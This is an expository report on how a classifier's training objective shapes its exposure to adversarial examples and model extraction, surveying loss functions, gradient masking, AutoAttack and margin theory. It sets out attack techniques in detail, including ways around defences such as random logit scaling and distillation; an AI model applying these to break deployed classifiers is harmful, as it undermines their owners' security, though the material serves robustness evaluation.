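# How a classifier's training objective affects its vulnerability to adversarial examples and model extraction

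## Training objectives, model families and the two attacks

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as an email to "spam" or "not spam", or a photograph to one of a thousand kinds of object. To train one, developers collect inputs with known labels, choose a family of possible models, and run an algorithm that searches the family for a model with a low value of the training objective on those examples. The training objective is cross-entropy for most neural networks, hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights for support vector machines, and Gini impurity for many decision trees.

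This report considers two kinds of attack on a trained classifier. In the first, an attacker changes an input slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. The changed input is called an adversarial example. In the second, called model extraction, an attacker sends the classifier many inputs and uses its answers to build a copy. The training objective affects vulnerability to both attacks because it helps determine which model training produces. How much it matters is harder to say, because comparisons of objectives usually involve different kinds of model as well.

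### Scores, margins and losses

In most classifiers, a score function computes a number for each class, and a decision rule then picks the class with the highest number. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a single score $f(x)$ is enough, and the rule predicts +1 when $f(x)$ is positive and −1 otherwise. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where $f(x)=0$.

The score margin is $z = y\,f(x)$, where $y$ is the true label. It is positive when the prediction is right and negative when the prediction is wrong. With several classes, the score margin is the true class's score minus the highest other score.

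The most direct way to train a classifier would be to minimise its error rate, which is the average of the 0-1 loss (1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one). Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) explain in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* that this is computationally intractable for many families of models. Part of the difficulty is that the 0-1 loss is a step function, so a small change to a model's parameters usually leaves the error count unchanged and a search algorithm has no slope to follow. Practitioners therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a function of $z$ that is easier to minimise and is high for wrong predictions and lower for right ones. The table gives the common surrogates and their values at three score margins, using natural logarithms.

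| Loss | Formula | $z=-2$ (wrong) | $z=0.5$ (barely right) | $z=3$ (right, high score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 1 if $z\le 0$, else 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic (binary cross-entropy) | $\log(1+e^{-z})$ | 2.13 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Hinge | $\max(0,\,1-z)$ | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Square | $(1-z)^2$ | 9 | 0.25 | 4 |

Logistic loss keeps falling as $z$ grows and never reaches zero. Hinge loss is zero from $z=1$ onwards, so an example that the model already classifies correctly by that margin adds nothing to the objective. Square loss is the squared difference between the score and the label. It rises again past $z=1$, so a correct prediction with a score of 3 has a higher loss than a score of 0, which favors neither class.

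The name "binary cross-entropy" comes from converting the score $f(x)$ into a probability. If the probability of the positive class is $e^{f(x)}/(1+e^{f(x)})$, the negative logarithm of the true label's probability is $\log(1+e^{-z})$. Neural networks with many classes similarly exponentiate each class's score, divide by the sum of the exponentials to get probabilities, and minimise the negative logarithm of the true class's probability.

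### What a score reveals about confidence

Inputs do not always settle their labels. Suppose that among all inputs identical to some $x$, a fraction $p$ belong to the positive class. If the model gives them all a score $s$ and the loss is $\phi$, the expected loss is

$$p\,\phi(s) + (1-p)\,\phi(-s).$$

Training with each loss pushes a model's score towards the value that minimises this expression. For square loss, the expression is $1 - 2(2p-1)s + s^2$, which is lowest at $s = 2p-1$. For logistic loss, setting the derivative to zero gives $e^s = p/(1-p)$. For hinge loss, the expression is a straight line, $1-(2p-1)s$, for scores between −1 and 1 and rises beyond either end, so the minimum is at +1 if $p$ is above one half and at −1 if it is below. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos tabulate these minimisers in *On the Design of Loss Functions for Classification*, along with the formulas, where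 they exist, for converting a score back into a probability.

| Loss | Best score | $p=0.6$ | $p=0.9$ | $p=0.99$ | Recovering $p$ from the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 | $e^s/(1+e^s)$ |
| Hinge | sign of $2p-1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | not possible |
| Square | $2p-1$ | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.98 | $(s+1)/2$ |

An ideal cross-entropy score is the logarithm of the odds, which spreads out probabilities close to 0 or 1. An ideal square-loss score is the probability, shifted and rescaled. An ideal hinge score indicates only which class is more likely, so inputs with a 60 per cent and a 99 per cent probability of belonging to the same class get the same score.

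The minimisers are derived by assuming that training can set the score at every input freely and that $p$ is known exactly from the data. Real models fall short of this because they have to fit finite data with a limited family of functions. *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding by Guo and colleagues that most deep networks trained with cross-entropy report confidences that do not match how often they are right. It also notes that cross-entropy can be problematic where $p$ is close to 0 or 1. The formula gives infinite log-odds at $p=1$, so no finite score minimises the loss there. A network's score may therefore carry a good deal of information without being a trustworthy probability. A support vector machine's scores also differ from the ideal ones, because they vary from input to input where the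 ideal scores would not.

All three best scores have the same sign as $2p-1$. Bartlett and colleagues call a loss with this property classification-calibrated. With unlimited data and a family flexible enough to hold any function, cross-entropy, hinge and square loss would all lead to the same predictions wherever data occur and $p$ differs from one half. Any difference in where they put the boundary must come from the finite sample, the limits of the family, the regularisation or the search algorithm. When a gap separates the classes, the decision boundary is not unique, as Hu and colleagues observe, and every boundary that runs through the gap has zero error. An attacker who nudges inputs into the gap moves them to where the training data provide the least evidence about the right answer.

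### Splitting criteria in decision trees

A decision tree sorts an input through a series of questions, each comparing one feature with a threshold ("is the third measurement at most 4.2?"), until it reaches an end point, or leaf. The learning algorithm builds the tree from the top down rather than by adjusting a single smooth score. At each node, it tries many feature-threshold pairs and keeps the one that leaves the two resulting groups purest.

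"Purest" needs a definition, and the splitting criterion supplies it. If a node holds a fraction $p_k$ of examples from class $k$, the two standard measures, in the form that scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* gives for its widely used software library, are

$$\text{Gini} = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k), \qquad \text{entropy} = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

With two classes, Gini impurity is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of examples in one class. Gini impurity and entropy are both zero when every example in a node has the same label, and highest when the classes are evenly mixed. *Robust Loss Functions for Training Decision Trees with Noisy Labels* (2023) explains that, up to a constant factor, Gini impurity is the lowest square loss that one fixed prediction can reach in the node, and entropy is the lowest cross-entropy.

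The algorithm scores a split by the average impurity of the two groups, weighted by their sizes. Take a node with 60 positive and 40 negative examples, whose Gini impurity is 0.48. A threshold that sends 45 positives and 5 negatives to the left, and the other 15 positives and 35 negatives to the right, produces groups with impurities of 0.18 and 0.42. The groups are the same size, so the split scores 0.30. Measured by entropy, the same split reduces impurity from 0.67 to 0.47. The algorithm chooses the candidate split with the lowest score, then repeats the procedure inside each group. Each split minimises impurity only at its own node, and the algorithm never revises earlier splits, so the finished tree is not guaranteed to be the best available.

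The tree assigns the same class probabilities to every input in a leaf, which are the class proportions among the training examples that landed there. Its output therefore changes only in jumps at the thresholds.

### Adversarial examples and model extraction

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes adversarial examples as modified inputs that resemble the originals but change the model's predictions in the way the attacker wants. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace the systematic study of these examples to two groups. Biggio and colleagues used small perturbations to evade both support vector machines and neural networks, and Szegedy and colleagues independently found the weakness in deep image classifiers and named it. Support vector machines are not typically trained with cross-entropy, so the vulnerability is not specific to that objective.

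"Slightly changed" requires a measure of size. The L2 norm of a change is its straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each feature. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single feature. The two norms can rank changes in opposite orders. On a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, shifting every pixel by 0.1 has an L-infinity size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 2.8, while shifting one pixel by 0.9 has a size of 0.9 in both. Comparing the robustness of two models therefore means little without specifying the norm.

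The boundary distance of an input is the size, in a given norm, of the smallest change that alters the prediction. A model is robust at an input for a radius $\varepsilon$ if no change of size $\varepsilon$ or less alters the prediction. Its robust accuracy at $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs on which it is both robust and correct. Brau and colleagues insist on correctness, which matters because a model can be robust at an input it misclassifies.

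NIST classifies model extraction as a privacy attack, since it exposes information about the model that its owner meant to keep secret. An attacker may want the parameters themselves or only a substitute model that behaves like the target. A substitute can be judged by its accuracy, the share of inputs on which it gives the true label, or by its fidelity, the share on which it gives the same label as the target, including when the target is wrong. These measures can differ. If a two-class target and its copy are each 90 per cent accurate, fidelity is 100 per cent when they err on the same inputs and 80 per cent when their errors never overlap. An attacker who wants to use a classifier without paying for it cares about accuracy. One who wants to test adversarial examples on the copy before using them on the target has more use for fidelity, especially near the decision boundary, where tests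 on ordinary inputs may not measure it.

Both attacks depend heavily on what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, and can calculate anything the owner can. An attacker with query access can only submit inputs and read the replies, as a customer of an online prediction service does. NIST counts both labels and confidences as possible replies, but the two differ enough to deserve separate names. Score-only access returns the confidences, and label-only access returns just the predicted class.

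### Four routes from the objective to the attack

The training objective can affect these attacks by changing the gradients an attacker follows, the distance from inputs to the decision boundary, the shape of that boundary, and the information in the model's outputs.

Gradients matter most to the white-box attacker. The input gradient of a loss has one number per feature and gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. Many attacks repeatedly step in that direction. Different losses have different slopes, so they produce different gradients from the same score function. But a weak gradient does not make a model safe. Under gradient masking, the gradients stall the attack or send it in the wrong direction even though adversarial examples exist nearby. An attacker who suspects this can try another loss or an attack that uses no gradients.

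Boundary distance, by contrast, does not depend on the attacker's method. It is tempting to read it off the score margin, and the two are easy to confuse because both go by the name "margin". Multiply all of a model's scores by ten and every score margin grows tenfold, while the boundary stays where it was. To turn one into the other takes a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how fast the scores can change as the input changes. If the L2 change in the scores is never more than $L$ times the L2 change in the input, then, as Brau and colleagues show, no change smaller than

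$$\frac{\text{highest score} - \text{second-highest score}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can alter the prediction. For an ordinary trained network $L$ is unknown, and the easy way to estimate it, multiplying together a bound for each layer, tends to give a value so large that the guaranteed distance is tiny. Exact answers are out of reach for big networks as well, since deciding whether a standard network is robust at a given radius is an NP-complete problem. Published distances are therefore mostly bounds. An attack that succeeds with a change of some size proves that the boundary is at least that close, and an attack that fails proves nothing.

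The shape of the boundary affects how much an attacker must learn in order to copy the model. A linear classifier over $d$ features has a flat boundary that $d$ weights and one offset describe completely, whichever loss it was trained with. A tree's boundary consists of flat pieces, each perpendicular to one feature's axis. A neural network's boundary can bend in far more complicated ways. The shape also affects whether an adversarial example built on one model works on another, because the same small change to the input has to cross both boundaries.

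The information in the replies depends on both the training objective's minimising score and what the interface returns. If a provider returns the scores of a well-fitted cross-entropy or square-loss model, each reply gives the attacker an estimate of $p$, and two nearby queries show how that estimate changes. A label reveals only which side of the boundary the input fell on, so an attacker who receives labels alone cannot see the difference between a log-odds score and a hinge score.

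### Objective and model family

Suppose an experimenter trains a neural network on cross-entropy and a decision tree on Gini impurity, then attacks both by following input gradients. The attack succeeds against the network but fails against the tree. Is the tree more robust because it was trained on Gini impurity?

The experiment cannot show that. A tree's output is constant within each leaf, so its input gradient is zero almost everywhere, whatever criterion was used to grow it. This includes entropy, which according to scikit-learn amounts to minimising cross-entropy, the network's own loss. The attack therefore failed because of the model family. Its failure also doesn't measure how far the data lie from the tree's decision boundary. The thresholds may be very close to the data, and an attacker could find this out by searching them directly.

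The same problem affects most comparisons between a "cross-entropy model" and a "Gini model". The cross-entropy model is typically a network fitted by gradient descent, with a curved or many-sided boundary, a penalty on large weights and scores that vary continuously. The Gini model is typically a tree grown greedily, with axis-aligned boundaries, a limit on depth and finitely many possible outputs. Any of these differences could explain why an attack works better on one model than on the other, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

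To isolate the effect of the objective, an experimenter has to hold the model family fixed and change only the quantity that training minimises. For example, they could train the same network architecture with cross-entropy and then with square loss, or run the same tree learner with Gini impurity and then with entropy. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine are also a good pair, because both fit a linear score and, given the same penalty on the weights, differ only in the loss. Keeping the objective fixed and changing the family is also useful, because any difference in the results is then not due to the objective.

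Two training runs with identical settings apart from the loss may also differ in effective regularisation. At $z=-2$, for example, square loss is about four times logistic loss, so the same weight penalty has less relative effect with square loss. The runs can also differ in ordinary accuracy. Hu and colleagues cite large experiments by Hui and Belkin in which square loss tended to do better on language tasks and cross-entropy was usually slightly more accurate on images. Robust accuracy counts only inputs that the model classifies correctly, so a gap in ordinary accuracy can be mistaken for a gap in robustness unless the experimenter reports both.

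## The gradient each loss gives an attacker

A white-box attacker who follows input gradients first has to pick a loss to climb. With two classes, score margin $z = y\,f(x)$ and loss $\phi(z)$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x\,\phi(z) = \phi'(z)\,\nabla_x z.$$

The margin gradient $\nabla_x z$ comes from the trained model and points in the direction that increases the score margin $z$ fastest. The slope of the loss, $\phi'(z)$, is the only part of the formula that changes when an attacker swaps one loss for another on the same model. The attacker wants to push $z$ below zero, so increasing the loss helps only where the slope is negative.

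The table gives the slopes at three score margins, all for inputs that the model classifies correctly.

| Loss | Slope $\phi'(z)$ | $z=0.5$ | $z=2$ | $z=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $-1/(1+e^{z})$ | −0.378 | −0.119 | about $-2\times10^{-9}$ |
| Hinge | −1 below $z=1$, 0 above | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Square | $2(z-1)$ | −1 | +2 | +38 |

The logistic slope is almost 200 million times smaller at $z=20$ than at $z=0.5$, but it is still negative, so the gradient keeps its direction. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes projected gradient descent (PGD) as the most popular white-box attack. The L-infinity form of PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry. It moves every feature up or down by a fixed amount, and pulls the input back whenever a step takes the perturbation beyond the permitted size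 $\varepsilon$. A gradient entry of two billionths therefore moves its feature just as far as an entry of 0.4. The attack stalls only when the computer rounds the entry to exactly zero.

Hinge loss is flat beyond $z=1$, so an attack that starts there has no direction to follow. Square loss slopes the wrong way for an attacker beyond $z=1$. The loss is 1 at both $z=2$ and the decision boundary, $z=0$, but it falls to zero between them, at $z=1$. An attacker who follows the gradient to increase the loss from $z=2$ therefore moves away from the boundary, for example to $z=3$, where the loss is 4 and the model is more confident in the right answer.

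Suppose an experimenter attacks the same score function three times from an input at $z=2$, changing the input to increase a different loss each time. The logistic attack moves the input toward the boundary, the hinge attack leaves it in place, and the square-loss attack moves it away. The boundary is the same in all three attacks, so the different results don't show a difference in robustness. An experimenter comparing networks trained with cross-entropy and square loss can mistake this effect for a difference in robustness if each network is attacked through its own training loss.

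### Attack losses built on score differences

An attacker doesn't have to use the training loss. With two classes, they can maximize $-z$, whose slope is −1 everywhere. Its gradient has the same direction as that of logistic loss, and it works equally well on a model trained with hinge or square loss.

With more classes, the choice of loss affects the direction of the gradient as well as its size. Write $f_k$ for the score of class $k$ and $p_k$ for the probability that the model derives from it. Rearranging the formula that Croce and Hein give, the input gradient of cross-entropy for an input of class $y$ is

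$$\sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x (f_i - f_y).$$

Each wrong class adds to the gradient a direction that raises its score relative to the true class's score, weighted by the probability the model assigns to that wrong class. If the model assigns the true class a probability near 1, every weight is close to zero.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, showed how much a defence can depend on this. Defensive distillation, a training method, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but their own attacks succeeded every time. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), they attribute the earlier failures to the way distillation enlarges the scores from which the network computes its probabilities. After modifying an existing attack to shrink the scores again, and making two other minor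 changes, they could make the network misclassify 96.4 per cent of a set of handwritten digits as a class of their choosing.

One of the losses they introduced, usually called the margin loss, has become standard. It is the score margin with its sign reversed:

$$\max_{i\neq y} f_i - f_y.$$

Some authors call this loss a hinge loss, but it lacks the cutoff that flattens the hinge loss used in training, so its slope never falls to zero.

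Adding a constant to every score leaves the margin loss unchanged, while multiplying the scores by 100 multiplies it by 100. Croce and Hein point out that a defender could in principle exploit this with an extreme rescaling. Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss removes the dependence by dividing by another difference of scores ("logits" is the usual name for a network's raw scores):

$$-\frac{f_y - \max_{i\neq y} f_i}{f_{(1)} - f_{(3)}},$$

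where $f_{(1)}$ and $f_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. The table works this out for a model that gives the true class a score of 10 and two wrong classes 8 and 5.

| Scores | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 5 | 0.133 | −2 | −0.4 |
| 60, 58, 55 (add 50) | 0.133 | −2 | −0.4 |
| 1000, 800, 500 (multiply by 100) | about $10^{-87}$ | −200 | −0.4 |

The classifier makes the same decision in all three rows, but in the last row the cross-entropy is too small to represent in single precision, and its gradient vanishes too.

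Croce and Hein observed this in a network that Atzmon and colleagues had published as a defence. It was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. PGD on cross-entropy barely reduced the network's accuracy, because nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the scores by a constant does not change any prediction, but it made the same attack far more effective.

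### AutoAttack and attacks without gradients

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which has since become a standard benchmark. Two of them are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, halving it when progress slows and restarting from the best point so far. One maximizes cross-entropy and the other maximizes a DLR loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses the model's scores but no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that improve its objective. AutoAttack counts an input as broken if any of the four succeeds.

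They ran it on 49 models from recent papers on defences. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases it was more than ten percentage points lower. Three of the CIFAR-10 models show that the choice of attack matters. The figures are percentages of test images still classified correctly.

| Defence | No attack | PGD on cross-entropy | PGD on DLR | Square Attack | All four |
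|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The first model seems almost immune to an attack that uses cross-entropy, but it has no robustness. Both PGD columns use the same step-size rule, so most of the gap comes from the loss, although the DLR attack also benefits from using several target classes. In the last row, the gradient-free attack beats every gradient-based attack. An attacker who knows the whole model should do at least as well as one who sees only its scores, so this suggests that the gradients are misleading.

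DLR was the most dependable of the four, never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any model, while the cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points behind. The choice of loss matters less on ordinary models. When Croce and Hein compared untargeted attacks on 43 models, average robust accuracy was 54.0 per cent with cross-entropy, 49.5 with the margin loss and 48.5 with DLR. They found only marginal differences for attacks limited by L2 size.

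Attackers also need gradient-free methods against decision trees, whose margin gradient is zero almost everywhere, but these methods still depend on the scores they receive. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes a defence that multiplies all the scores by a new random number at every query. The predicted class stays the same, but a search that compares scores across queries will keep bad candidates and discard good ones. An attacker may be able to get around this with the DLR loss, which doesn't change when the scores are rescaled or shifted by a constant. The logarithms of the returned probabilities are the rescaled scores plus a constant, so the random multiplier cancels out if there are at least three classes and the provider doesn't round the probabilities.

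### Floating-point errors under cross-entropy

A model's cross-entropy gradient disappears when the model is so confident that the exponential in the loss underflows, meaning that the computer rounds it to zero. Yu and Xu, in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, calculated that this happens when the gap between the two highest scores reaches about 16.6 in half precision, 103 in single precision and 744 in double precision. Most gaps in the network of Atzmon and colleagues are in the thousands. In two other defences whose robustness PGD overestimates, the gaps are below 10, so underflow cannot explain the overestimate.

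For those models, Yu and Xu blame rounding errors, which grow in relative terms as the input approaches the boundary and the gap closes. They rescale the scores at every step so that the gap is about 1, then compute cross-entropy. On a defence called hypersphere embedding, whose gaps are all below 1, attacks using plain cross-entropy left 61.4 per cent of images correctly classified, compared with 55.4 per cent for the margin loss and 53.9 per cent for the rescaled cross-entropy. The lowest figure known from a much longer combination of attacks was 53.7 per cent.

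Rescaling clearly works, but reducing rounding error may not be the main reason. Yu and Xu ran the attack in half, single and double precision, and plain PGD gave nearly the same robust accuracy in all three. If rounding were the problem, double precision should have removed most of it. With more than two classes, rescaling also changes the weights $p_i$ in the gradient formula, and therefore the mix of wrong classes that the attack targets. A better mix could account for much of the gain.

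A follow-up by Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, replaces the fixed gap of 1 with a scale recomputed at each step. They acknowledge that the improvement is small. On the strongest CIFAR-10 model they tested, robust accuracy was 65.95 per cent with the new loss, 65.96 with the old one and 65.87 with AutoAttack, which takes about fifty times as many steps. But on a network trained with a method called MMA, robust accuracy was 47.1 per cent with the new loss and only 39.8 with AutoAttack. A well-chosen loss can replace most of an ensemble on most models, but an evaluator cannot know in advance which models will be exceptions.

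Underflow can occur in an undefended classifier trained in the ordinary way. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. The problem is easy, with only two classes, and the networks became accurate. PGD and two related attacks failed against the three convolutional networks because numerical instability made the computed gradients zero. Some images were still classified correctly even when the attacker could change them without limit. This cannot be real robustness, because such an attacker could replace a picture of an empty bubble with one of a filled bubble. The DLR loss needs a third class score, so Mahmood and colleagues adapted it to two classes, and the adapted loss overcame the gradient masking.

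### Imbalanced gradients and label smoothing

A correctly computed gradient can still steer an attack in the wrong direction. The gradient of the margin loss is the sum of one part that raises the highest wrong score and another that lowers the true class's score. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when the two parts point in opposite directions and one is much larger.

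They illustrate this with a classifier whose input is a single number, which starts at 0 and can move anywhere between -2 and 2. Moving right lowers the true class's score, and moving left raises the wrong class's score. The true class's score has the steeper slope at the starting point, so an attack on the margin loss moves right and ends at +2, where the prediction is still correct, and misses the adversarial examples on the left.

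Their margin decomposition attack avoids this problem by splitting the margin loss into two parts. It uses only one part for the first 20 of 100 steps, then the full margin loss for the remaining 80. The next restart begins with the other part. The table shows the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks, all trained on adversarial examples, under attacks that change each pixel by up to 8 out of 255 brightness levels. The PGD attack works by increasing cross-entropy.

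| Training method | No attack | PGD | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25 | 73.05 | 45.07 | 36.46 |
| Feature scattering | 89.98 | 69.35 | 42.16 | 36.65 |
| Bilateral | 90.73 | 61.20 | 39.39 | 36.61 |
| Standard | 87.25 | 45.32 | 44.70 | 44.45 |

The three newer methods all do worse than the standard one under AutoAttack, although they seem much better under PGD. Ma and colleagues built their own ensemble with margin decomposition, but it never beat AutoAttack by more than 0.4 points, and on a few models it did no better. Their work is more valuable for its explanation than for the added attack strength.

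All three overestimated methods use label smoothing, which changes the training objective. Ordinary cross-entropy training sets the true class's target probability to 1. Label smoothing lowers it to $1-\delta$ and divides the remaining $\delta$ equally among the other $N-1$ classes. With ten classes and $\delta=0.75$, the targets are 0.25 for the true class and 0.083 for each of the others. The loss is then lowest when the true class's score exceeds each of the others by $\log 3$, or 1.1, whereas with unsmoothed labels the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. So the smoothed network is not masking its gradients through overconfidence. Ma and colleagues suggest instead that smoothing pushes the wrong classes towards equal scores and shrinks their gradients, so that the true class's part dominates.

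They tested this by training the same architecture with and without smoothing.

| Training | PGD | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary, with smoothing | 10.86 | 0.00 |
| On adversarial examples | 45.32 | 44.70 |
| On adversarial examples, with smoothing | 51.15 | 44.54 |

This comparison isolates the effect of the training objective. Smoothing raised accuracy under PGD by 11 points in one case and 6 in the other, but it gave no benefit under the stronger attack in either case.

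The effect can be much larger when smoothing is combined with other training choices. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, trained a network on adversarial examples made by adding heavy random noise and then taking one gradient step. Without smoothing, PGD reduced the network's accuracy to zero. As they increased $\delta$ to 0.75, accuracy under PGD rose to about 75 per cent. Most of the effect disappeared when they trained on examples from a ten-step attack instead. They argue that smoothing flattens the loss only close to the training data, so a short search can miss adversarial examples a little further out. Their own attack takes its direction partly from a second network trained without smoothing.

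The problem still appears in *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026), which reports a training method that masks parts of the input. The method strongly resisted standard gradient attacks but had nearly zero accuracy under PGD with the DLR loss. Adding a penalty on the spread of the scores and a consistency term restored a good deal of accuracy under DLR but reduced accuracy under the cross-entropy attacks.

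### Telling masking from robustness

Researchers often check for masking with tests that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner proposed in 2018. In each test, they look for a result that would make no sense if the gradients were sound. Ma and colleagues applied the tests to the adversarial interpolation model, with the following results.

| Sign of masking | Result on the model |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | No: 23.1 per cent success against 27.5 |
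| An unlimited attack falls short of 100 per cent success | No: it reached 100 |
| Attacks without the model's gradients beat PGD | No: 10.9 per cent by transfer from another model and 24.8 by gradient-free search, against 27.5 |
| Random sampling succeeds where PGD fails | No: 100,000 samples around each image found nothing |

The model shows no sign of masking, yet its accuracy drops from 73 per cent under PGD to 36 per cent under AutoAttack. Three other models whose robustness had been overestimated also passed these tests. Passing them all is therefore weak evidence of robustness, although failing one is good evidence of masking. Running a much longer PGD attack also did little to expose the overestimate. With 400 steps and 100 restarts, it lowered the model's accuracy on a sample of 1,000 images only from 72.5 to 70.7 per cent.

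The unlimited attack is still worth running because it takes little compute and its result is easy to interpret. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a version for defences that pass each image through a lossy compressor before classifying it. A 400-step PGD attack with a large $\varepsilon$ defeated every model except one, and the paper attributes that model's apparent robustness to masking.

Changing the attack loss is a more thorough test. If robust accuracy falls sharply when the attacker switches from cross-entropy to the margin loss or DLR, or just divides the scores by a constant, then the earlier figure was partly due to gradient masking. An evaluator can also count the gradient entries that are exactly zero. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a widely used checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which includes using several different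 kinds of attack, confirming that each has converged, and adapting attacks to the particular defence. The attacks need checking too, because one that works on one model may fail on another. AttackBench, described in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), scores an attack by how close its changes to the input come to the smallest found by any tested attack, within a fixed number of queries.

All these methods can only lower the estimate of a model's robustness. For most large networks, the provable robustness is far below that estimate, but occasionally the two are close. Croce and Hein tested a handwritten-digit classifier whose developers had trained it to be verifiable. Verification guaranteed a robust accuracy of at least 93.32 per cent, and AutoAttack lowered the estimate to 93.96 per cent, so masking could be inflating that estimate by at most 0.64 percentage points.

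## Margins in linear and kernel classifiers

Anyone who knows a linear classifier's weights can calculate the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary, so they can measure the training objective's effect on that distance without running an attack. For a large network, an attack gives only an upper limit on the distance.

A linear classifier's score is $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$, where $w$ holds one weight per feature and $b$ is an offset called the bias. Changing the input by $\delta$ changes the score by $w\cdot\delta$, and the input reaches the boundary once the score has moved by $|f(x)|$. How far a change of size $\varepsilon$ can move the score depends on the norm. Under the L2 norm, the attacker does best by moving along the weight vector, which moves the score by $\varepsilon$ times the L2 norm of $w$. Under L-infinity, they shift every feature by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction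 helps, and the score moves by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, known as the L1 norm of $w$. An attacker may instead face a limit on the L1 norm of the change, so that moving one feature by 2 costs the same as moving two features by 1. They then spend the whole budget on the feature with the largest weight. The multiplier in each case is the dual norm of the weights, $\|w\|_*$, and

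$$\text{boundary distance} = \frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_*}.$$

Take $w=(3,4)$, $b=0$ and an input $x=(1,1)$ with label +1. The score is 7.

| Norm of the change | Dual norm of $w$ | Boundary distance | A nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | $\sqrt{9+16}=5$ | 1.4 | (0.16, −0.12) |
| L-infinity | $3+4=7$ | 1 | (0, 0) |
| L1 | $\max(3,4)=4$ | 1.75 | (1, −0.75) |

Multiplying $w$ by ten increases the score and all three dual norms tenfold, so the distances stay the same. Logistic loss falls from 0.0009 to about $4\times10^{-31}$, square loss rises from 36 to 4,761, and hinge loss stays at zero. Training therefore affects a linear model's robustness only through the direction of $w$ and the size of $b$ relative to $w$.

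### Two routes to the maximum margin

If a linear boundary can separate the classes, usually many can. The maximum-margin boundary is the one whose nearest training example is as far away as possible in L2 distance. A correctly classified example with score margin $z$ lies $z/\|w\|_2$ from the boundary. If the weights are scaled so that the smallest score margin is 1, the nearest example is $1/\|w\|_2$ away. Finding the maximum margin therefore means finding the shortest $w$ that gives every example a score margin of at least 1.

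A linear support vector machine (SVM) does this by minimising

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2+\sum_i\max(0,\,1-z_i).$$

On separable data with a small enough $\lambda$, the objective is minimized by the shortest weights that give zero hinge loss. With a larger $\lambda$, the minimizing weights are shorter but leave some score margins below 1, and the boundary generally moves away from the maximum-margin one. Without the penalty, gradient descent on hinge loss stops as soon as every score margin reaches 1, even if the boundary is not the maximum-margin one.

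Logistic loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps lengthening the weights forever. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction of the weights nevertheless settles down. For separable data, a small enough step size and no bias term, the weights after $t$ steps are

$$w(t)=\hat w\,\log t+\rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ is the maximum-margin solution and the remainder $\rho(t)$ grows so slowly that it stops affecting the direction. No penalty is needed. Each example pulls on the weights with a force of roughly $e^{-z}$. If one example has a score margin of 5 and another 10, the first pulls about 150 times harder. Double the weights and the ratio becomes about 22,000. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary have any influence, just as in an SVM.

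The result depends on how quickly the loss flattens out. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves it for a large family of losses whose tails shrink faster than any polynomial, and finds that it fails for heavier tails. If the pull shrank like $1/z^2$, for example, an example twice as far away would still pull a quarter as hard however long training ran, so distant examples would keep their influence. The result also depends on the optimiser. Soudry and colleagues rescaled one feature of a small dataset and trained on it with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. After two million passes through the data, Adam had not converged to the maximum-margin direction, whereas plain gradient descent had approached it. Large steps do not seem to prevent convergence. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends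 the result to constant step sizes too large for the original proof.

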